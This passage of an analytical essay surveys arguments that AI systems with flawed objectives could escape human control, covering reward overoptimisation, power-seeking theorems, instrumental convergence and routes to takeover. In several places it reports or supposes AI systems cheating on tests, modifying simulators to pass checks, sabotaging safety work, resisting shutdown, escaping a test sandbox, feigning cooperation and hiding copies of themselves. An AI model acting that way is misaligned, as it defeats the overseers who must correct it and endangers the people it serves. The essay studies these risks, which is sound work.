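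Both studies used models that are now old. For many tasks, developers have since replaced the reward model with an automatic check, such as a set of programming tests. These checks are also proxies, and in Anthropic's 2025 programming experiment, the model learned to pass the tests by cheating.

In all these cases overoptimisation produced bad answers or bad code, and developers could notice the problem and start again. The curves show that a proxy can fail when it is optimised hard, but worse chatbot answers are far less serious than a catastrophe.

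### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Competition for resources can turn a disappointing result into a disastrous one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes that people care about and a machine whose objective includes only $J$ of them ($J < L$). More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited.

Their example is a system that recommends content on a social platform. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is represented by a number, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the numbers can total at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and on space. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because diversity and well-being are hard to measure.

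Suppose that the platform starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. Nothing in its objective makes the system stop there, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

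Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds in general. If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could reduce one of those attributes a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Roughly, a big enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the missing attributes must be able to fall far enough.

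Neth accepts that this kind of failure happens but argues that the condition doesn't explain it. He imagines a world with two good things, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can be negative, the true value is $x + y$, and the limit on resources is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with 2 units of each, its value rises from 4 to 4.25, and people are better off despite losing all beauty. The theorem guarantees a loss only if beauty can fall low enough, and here it can't fall below zero.

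Neth argues that the condition is also too strict, because it excludes any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get. Such scales are reasonable, and a machine with an incomplete objective can do harm on them too. The theorem also describes only where the machine ends up in the long run, not how soon the harm begins.

These criticisms weaken the claim that an incomplete objective must lead to unlimited loss, but the argument about loss of control doesn't depend on that claim. It depends on whether the lowest possible levels of the omitted attributes are tolerable, which we can't determine from the theorem. If breathable air were one of those attributes, for example, its lowest possible level would be intolerable.

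Neth also points out that a proxy can be wrong even if it includes everything people care about, because it may weigh those things incorrectly. In the platform example, suppose the designers include all four attributes but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The system then pushes revenue to 9.9 and leaves the others at about 1 each, for a total of 12.8, which is worse than the result of omitting diversity and well-being altogether.

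*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers objectives that include everything people care about but give some of it the wrong weight. Its example is a restaurant whose AI manager has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. If the objective weights the two wrongly, the manager may give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Even so, it always ends up in an efficient state, where more of one good thing would mean less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that the worst outcome such an objective can produce is as bad as the worst efficient state. An objective that includes everything people care about can therefore be disastrous only if some efficient state is disastrous.

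### One wrong value among many

A proxy may also be right about nearly every outcome but badly wrong about one. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction while two trains approach. The agent can leave the junction in four states, and its values match human ones in three of them.

| State of the junction | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
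| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

To vary how hard the agent optimises, they use a Boltzmann optimiser, which gives each state $x$ the probability

$$\Omega_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}},$$

where $p$ is the starting probability, $g$ the agent's value and $k$ its optimising power. Suppose that all four states start with a probability of one quarter. At power 0 the probabilities do not change, and the expected human value is 0.50. At power 10 the crash has a probability of 70%, and the expected human value is 0.26. At power 50 the crash is more than 99% likely, and the expected value is 0.006.

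The error does harm immediately in this small world because it affects one state in four. In a larger world, the agent can seem successful at first. If the railway has a hundred states of each harmless kind and still only one crash, the expected human value starts at 0.66 and rises to 0.85 at power 10, as the agent learns to let the trains go straight. It then drops to 0.36 at power 50 and 0.004 at power 100. Someone who had tested the agent only up to power 10 would therefore have reason to give it more power.

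Cross and colleagues ask how accurate an agent's values would have to be to exclude such an outcome. They call a set of values catastrophic if growing power eventually drives the expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation. Values run from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human ones in at most a share $\beta$ of the states, and $|X|$ is the number of states. Two theorems follow:

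- **Theorem 4.1.** If people do not value all states equally and consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass the test if and only if $\beta \ge 1/|X|$.
- **Theorem 4.2.** If people's values take at least three different levels and they consider $m$ states perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass the test if and only if $\beta \ge (m+1)/|X|$.

The first theorem shows that a single wrong value is enough for catastrophe, since the agent may rate the worst state as perfect. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, and the test would have to rule out an error in every one. The second theorem is more encouraging. If people would be perfectly happy with many states, a catastrophic agent must undervalue all of them and overvalue the worst state. Otherwise a perfect state would tie for first place, and the agent might choose it. In a world of 1,000 states of which 99 are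 perfect, the agent would need to be wrong about at least 100. Whether people would be perfectly happy with that many states depends on human values.

Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, which might represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. In this world, a catastrophic agent can pass any test of this kind, however strict. They construct such an agent by taking human values and adding a spike at the worst point. The spike is so thin that random sampling would almost never hit it.

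These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and "human values, except at this one point" is more complicated than human values alone. To calculate how likely a catastrophic proxy is, we would need to know better than anyone now does which functions count as simple for a particular training process.

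The experiments on training also suggest that unintended objectives look different from spikes. For example, testers could expose the CoinRun agent's objective of running right with a few varied levels. But real developers have much weaker guarantees than the theorems assume. Cross and colleagues imagine a test that samples the whole world, whereas a company can sample only situations it can produce and judge. A simple objective that is right in all of those situations could still be wrong in most of the situations a far more capable system could bring about.

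### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to convey about their preferences to make a very capable agent safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. With such an objective, a designer who does not know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it. This makes these objectives attractive but also dangerous, because the designer has not considered most of the ways the agent might succeed.

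The main theorem sets a minimum:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $r^*$ is the true reward function, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the designers like it, and $\hat r$ is the proxy that the agent maximises.
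- $I(r^*; \hat r)$ is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true preferences. A designer who sends the agent a message of $k$ bits cannot convey more than $k$.
- $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the expected attainability of an outcome $o$: the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. The symbol $\sup_o$ picks out the highest such chance among all outcomes.
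- $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises an objective that contains no information about the designers' preferences or the environment. Among such objectives, the theorem uses the one with the best average.
- $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold. An average true reward below it counts as catastrophic.
- $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, here between two such coins. For probabilities $p$ and $q$, it equals $p \log_2 (p/q) + (1-p)\log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$ bits.

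Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The KL divergence is then 2.33 bits, and multiplying it by a million gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits.

The multiplication is needed because telling the agent about one safe outcome isn't enough. That outcome will probably be impossible, so the agent needs a second choice, a third and so on, until it reaches one it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the list must contain about a million safe outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether another is, and the designers have to supply the information for each one separately.

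Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent could hardly do this, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted. Designers can add a rule against this trick once they know about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

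### Testing the information bound

The 2.3 million bits in the worked case come to about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. A human choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million choices, which is expensive but possible. A language model can also learn about human preferences from its training text, which contains far more than 290 kilobytes.

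Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent, meaning a complete record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes. Listing millions or billions of outcomes would then be infeasible. But by their own analysis, the KL term grows with the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe one fully. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, however long the full record is. Terabytes are needed only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

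Nearly all conceivable histories of a power grid may be disasters, just as nearly all random strings of letters are gibberish. But English sentences have so much in common that a grammar and a dictionary cover an enormous number of them without listing each one. The assumption of independent rewards is the weakest part of the theorem because it rules out any such shortcut.

Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption in their second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups whose members all have the same reward, so an agent that knows the reward of one member knows the reward of every member. The rewards of different groups remain independent. The formula is the same except that it uses the attainability of a group, the chance that the agent can bring about any member of it.

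Grouping histories could change the result completely. If one group consisted of all the histories in which the grid keeps running safely, a capable agent could probably bring about one of them. With a group attainability of one half, the minimum in the worked case drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If either every member of a group is attainable or none is, grouping doesn't raise the attainability at all. That assumption seems too strong for large groups, because a storm may prevent one way of running the grid safely and leave many others open. The effect of grouping probably lies between these two extremes, but neither theorem establishes where.

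Marklund and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that a capable agent with an arbitrary objective does very badly by human standards, while a system that acts at random does little harm. They compare a humanoid robot that follows random instructions and falls over with a superintelligent one that pursues a random objective and so rearranges the world into something unrecognisable. The assumption is plausible, and the theorem builds on it to give the amount of information needed to escape that outcome.

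Finally, the result applies to an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop reinforcement learning early and deploy a model with frozen weights, which does not explicitly maximise anything. The theorem covers such a model only if it behaves as though it maximises an objective, and the evidence so far on whether language models do this is mixed.

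### Stopping short of the maximum

If the danger comes from optimising too hard, an obvious response is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove a result in favour of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They consider an agent that chooses a mixture $P$ of policies, or ways of acting, to maximise

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

Here $P_0$ is a mixture of the best policies that require no knowledge of the environment or the designers' preferences. The second term keeps the agent close to this harmless starting point, and $\lambda$ determines how far the agent can move from it. The theorem is that, however small an amount of information we choose, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a value of $\lambda$ at which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the harmless policies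 sometimes do better than others. A system with limited capability can therefore be both safe and useful, even if its objective is crude.

This theorem, too, proves only that some improvement exists. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem gives no method for finding the right $\lambda$. On the larger railway, power 10 is much better than power 50, but only someone who knows about the agent's mistaken view of crashes could tell where to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold score. Developers of a commercial model can approximate that score by asking people to judge the model's work during training, as long as people are able to judge it. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation that leaves a safety margin, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilisers,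 which choose at random from the best-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything its objective leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the designers have to prevent side effects on many things they were unable to write down.

Their other remedy is to let people replace the objective as circumstances change. On the social platform, the designers would reward revenue and engagement until diversity and well-being became more pressing, and then reward those instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a sequence of such updates can keep improving outcomes, even though each objective is incomplete. The proof assumes that the machine sacrifices the missing attributes only when it gains something by doing so, and that it changes the world slowly enough for people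 to react.

Updating the objective over time is much closer to how companies actually work than keeping a single fixed one. Developers retrain their models regularly, and most of the failures in this section would be temporary if someone noticed them and changed the objective. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the machine must not hinder people from making the change, and a machine that scores highly only while it keeps its present objective may have a reason to hinder them.

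## Why a system with the wrong objective could end human control

People can tolerate a wrong objective as long as they can replace it. The last premise of the argument is that they will be unable to correct a superintelligent system in time. Defenders of this premise argue that such a system would have reason to resist correction even if no one built it to, because resisting would help it achieve almost any objective.

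### Different ends, similar means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot built only to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. A robot can have such drives without having urges or feelings.

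Bostrom developed the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for computing digits of π as for curing diseases. The thesis is about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals training will produce. But it does imply that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous could still pursue a silly goal. Some philosophers would reject the thesis because they believe that anyone who fully understands a moral truth will be motivated to act on it.

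Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The goals he lists are preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. If he is right, people can predict some of what a system is likely to pursue even when they don't know its final goal.

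### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves a version of this claim. It models the world as a set of states, with moves between them and a reward for each state.

A small decision tree shows the idea. An agent can shut down, in which case it stays off for ever, or it can go on to a junction. From the junction it can enter room A or room B, where it then stays. Suppose that the agent cares only about the reward of the state it ends up in, and that the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders:

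| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Going on is best in four cases out of six, although none of the rewards was for survival itself. With nine rooms behind the junction, it would be best in nine cases out of ten. The general theorem applies to two such branches. If the futures available on the first branch include a relabelled copy of those on the second, then the first branch is optimal under at least half of the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states.

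Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a possible reward function, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward an agent can collect from state $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula averages over reward functions. It leaves out $R(s)$, the reward of the current state, because the agent can't change which state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

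The effect depends on the agent planning ahead. An agent that values only the reward of its next state has no reason to prefer the junction, because the junction's own reward is as likely to be low as high. The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach the states on the two branches by another move, so it doesn't cover many choices that the agent could reverse.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

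The theorem concerns optimal policies. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal one collects as much reward as possible. No trained system is optimal in this sense, and Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies for later work.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with the weaker condition that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes. They also strengthened the earlier count, so that in one small example avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of the shuffled rewards instead of half. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once. They speculate that different rewards would train an advanced agent to have different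 goals, so most rewards would produce an agent that seeks power.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar narrowed the question further, to the goals that an agent could have learned from its training. They argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) builds on both results, but treats whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable as an open empirical question. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. If he is right, a theorem about which policies get the most reward is poor evidence of what training produces.

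### What an agent with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources are useful to have, and that it is rational to pursue them. The first may be true even when the second is false. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Likewise, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to develop new technology.

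Gallow then takes the orthogonality thesis literally and draws an agent's desires at random, giving each complete way the world could go an independent number for how much the agent likes it. Given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when there are more options or several decisions in a row. The agent leans towards acts with more certain results, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that lead to more choices later.

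The bias towards keeping desires has the same source as the result in the decision tree. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires leaves two possible futures open, while adopting new ones leaves only one. If each of the three futures is equally likely to be the one it likes most, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

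None of this amounts to a desire for survival. Gallow imagines that the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards more choices makes it more likely to play. Getting rid of humanity might also leave the agent with fewer decisions to make, since other agents force decisions on it, and the outcome of the attempt would be hard to predict. Even if a bias makes disaster more likely, disaster may still be unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

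Gallow's argument is weakest in its assumption, which he grants for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are drawn at random. His agent has a separate attitude to every complete history, including each act it performs along the way. It may rank a history with a trillion digits of π very high and one with a trillion and one very low, so extra computers are as likely to lead to a worse history as a better one. Developers, however, train systems to get results, and mostly don't mind which harmless steps lead to them. An objective such as "as many correct digits as possible" ranks countless histories by a single quantity, which resources usually increase. Gallow's argument therefore counts against the claim that *nearly all* goals call for resources and survival, but much less against the claim that open-ended goals about results do. Gallow himself suggests that an agent trained for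 a task may be more likely to want to perform it.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. On its account, an agent must take the means to the goals it currently has, so an agent that drops a goal never neglects the means to a goal it still holds. One reader replied in an online discussion of the paper that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values anyway, because people are roughly like that and current AIs seem to be a bit like that too. The argument about loss of control needs only such a prediction about behavior, even if rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals.

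### How much power an agent would want

Suppose that a system does seek some power. A catastrophe requires it to seek enough to end human control, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has established this. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as money or power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
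- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

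Thorstad argues that the theorem about optimal policies shows only that agents tend to keep their options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture in a few lines that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Power in their sense is also compatible with any goal, and even an agent that wanted only to save the whales would seek it.

He also shows how much the result depends on how we draw the tree. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a closed network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has three states in the tree above, there are five final states, and entering Dreamland is best for three fifths of the reward orders. Defenders of the theorem could accept that agents would go there, but then designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. More sensibly, they could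 reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, because nothing of interest happens in any of them. But that reply gives up the counting, and the argument then has to be about what agents actually value.

Thorstad's last objection to the theorem resembles Belrose and Pope's objection to counting the objectives that fit the training data. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would have them rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street. It doesn't follow that the person is helpful by luck, because upbringing doesn't produce values at random, and neither does training an AI system.

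The case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has to rest on evidence about training, and Thorstad finds that evidence weak. A system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. Disaster would require a system that gives human control far too little weight, or that values something else so strongly that it can outweigh any amount of harm to people. Russell's best-known example is a machine told to cure cancer quickly, which gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, the model rejected it and gave the right moral reasons. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the argument, calls this the problem of the "wise fool", in which critics are asked to believe in a machine wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see why it shouldn't.

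Bostrom would answer that such a machine may fully understand why and not care. What a model says about a hypothetical plan is also weak evidence of what it will do. Anthropic's models that had learned to cheat on programming tests went on to sabotage a safety project, and they probably knew that sabotage is wrong. Still, sabotaging some code is far less extreme than seeking to disempower humanity, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show a system would go that far. But he doesn't show that a superintelligent system wouldn't, and he mostly claims only that the burden of proof is on those who think it would.

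### Whether machines need a drive to survive

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks this worry projects human nature onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have an instinct for survival and dominance because they evolved, and that machines, which did not evolve, can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

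Russell's standard reply is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The decision tree illustrates the same point, since continuing to operate is the better option even though the tree includes no survival instinct. LeCun's observation about evolution is therefore correct but doesn't address the instrumental argument. AI systems might also acquire something like a survival instinct without evolving, since language models learn from text by people who want to stay alive and could imitate that attitude.

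LeCun's stronger point is that engineers can add objectives and safeguards that outweigh an unwanted tendency. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this. The coffee example is also less alarming than it sounds, because fetching coffee takes five minutes, hardly anyone will try to switch the robot off in that time, and the robot has no further reason to stay on once the coffee is on the table. A reason to resist shutdown becomes important only when a system's task is long or never finished. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, though it isn't clear that they did so to pursue a long-term goal.

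### From resources to control

A system can seek resources without threatening anyone's control, as companies do every day. An early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares shows when seeking resources becomes a threat. They divide the universe into regions, each of which contributes to an agent's total score. People live in one of the regions, and $c$ is the largest difference that anything happening there can make to the score. If the agent would gain more than $c$ elsewhere by stripping that region of resources, it will interfere with the region. If $c$ is 10, a gain of 12 is always enough. A gain of 8 may also be enough, because stripping the region may lower the score there by less than 10.

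Thorstad replies that designers choose these numbers, and could give the human region a large weight or cap what the agent can gain elsewhere. If the agent could never gain as much elsewhere as it would lose by stripping the human region, it would have no reason to strip it, however capable it became. This is true of the model, but designers of trained networks have no such number to set and can only try to produce something similar through training.

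People could also lose control before resources run short. If a system has an open-ended objective and foresees that people would change that objective, those people are an obstacle from the start. The system would better achieve its present objective by appearing to cooperate, making itself hard to replace, or hiding copies of itself. Whether any of these would work depends on how far its abilities exceed those of the people and machines monitoring it, and on how much access people have given it. Researchers have described two main ways the system could gain the advantage.

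### An abrupt route through a large lead

The abrupt route begins when AI systems take over AI research. Better systems would do the research faster and so produce their successors sooner. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, then in theory any number of doublings would fit into $12/(1-0.8) = 60$ months. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The supply of chips for experiments could also limit progress, because chip factories take years to build.

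In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take seriously the possibility that a superintelligent system could end human control. AI could improve software, hardware and hardware production, and systems that can copy themselves could come to outnumber people. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. Some writers expect the first state with a superintelligence to be able to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that if the state can't control the system, the system might dominate instead.

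The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could thwart an AI-enabled first strike with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

The latest evidence on automated AI research is mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.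 *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) independently tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An intelligence explosion should make that rate increase, and so far there is little sign of an increase.

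The abrupt route therefore requires three things. AI research must keep speeding up despite scarce chips and harder problems. A system must turn its lead in capability into power over the physical world before rivals, including other AI systems, can respond. It must also pursue its objective steadily through a long, complicated plan, which current models do badly.

### A gradual route without a decisive moment

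Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a slower loss of control. In the first part of his *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), machine learning makes society much better at improving whatever it can measure, while progress on everything else lags. For example, police forces reduce the number of reported crimes, which is easier than preventing crimes. As such systems take over more decisions, human reasoning has less and less influence on where society is heading, and people gradually lose control.

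In the second part, some systems learn to seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to get it. People notice small failures and correct them, which favours the systems that fail less visibly. Eventually a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack puts so many automated systems under strain that they fail together, and people no longer know how to run things without them. This "bang" doesn't require any one system to have a large lead over the others.

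*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill most of those roles, these institutions will have less reason to serve people. Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent, because governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. The changes would also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer employ many people could use their profits to influence laws and the media.

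Gallow, Thorstad and LeCun all dispute claims about what a single agent would want, so their objections hardly affect this version. But it depends on three other conditions. First, AI would have to be cheaper than people and at least as good in nearly all work that matters, including the work of government. Second, every firm or country that kept people in charge would have to be at a competitive disadvantage. Third, voters and owners would have to let the change happen while they still had the power to stop it. The third condition is the easiest to doubt, because the change would take place in full view. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still fail to stop it, since each step may be profitable and the institutions they would use to object would also be changing.

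Gradual disempowerment also fits Chin and colleagues' broad definition of lost control better than it fits the five premises. If nobody can redirect the economy, people have lost control, but the cause may be competition among many obedient systems rather than one system's mistaken objective.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to both routes. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and power companies want proof before they rely on a new system.

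Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that a very capable system has only as much power as people give it. Developers and customers can withhold permissions, monitor a system's actions and install automatic cut-offs, and they have commercial reasons to do so, because a business can't use a system that it can't control. On this view, the story of a machine that turns on everyone leaves out that people would give it control of important things only after it had proved reliable with less important ones.

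Some recent evidence supports them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match, so writing code was evidently not the only bottleneck.

The case is weaker for AI companies. They can use a new model in their own research long before hospitals approve it, and the rise in Anthropic's figure took six months. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the gradual route and make it harder to turn a technical lead into physical power, but it wouldn't stop research inside a company from speeding up. Limits on a system's power also have to hold against the system itself, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test and attacked another company. A good record in minor jobs is reassuring only if the system will behave the same way when the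 stakes are higher, and people who worry about hidden objectives doubt that it will.

### Putting a number on the risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

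| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% |
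| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The date matters less to the result than one might expect, since complete certainty about the first premise would only lift the 5% to 8%. Small changes spread over several premises matter more. If we add ten percentage points to each of the first five numbers, the answer becomes 12%. If we subtract ten, it becomes 2%.

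Yudkowsky has objected to this kind of calculation, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, because few people are willing to give a stage a probability close to 100%. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to only 11%. People also find it hard to fully assume that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the next one. If developers have already deployed power-seeking systems, for instance, they are probably worse at noticing danger than we would otherwise think, which makes the next stage more likely too.

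The size of this error can be large. Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of five premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every premise then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The right answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9^5 + 0.1^5\right) \approx 0.30,$$

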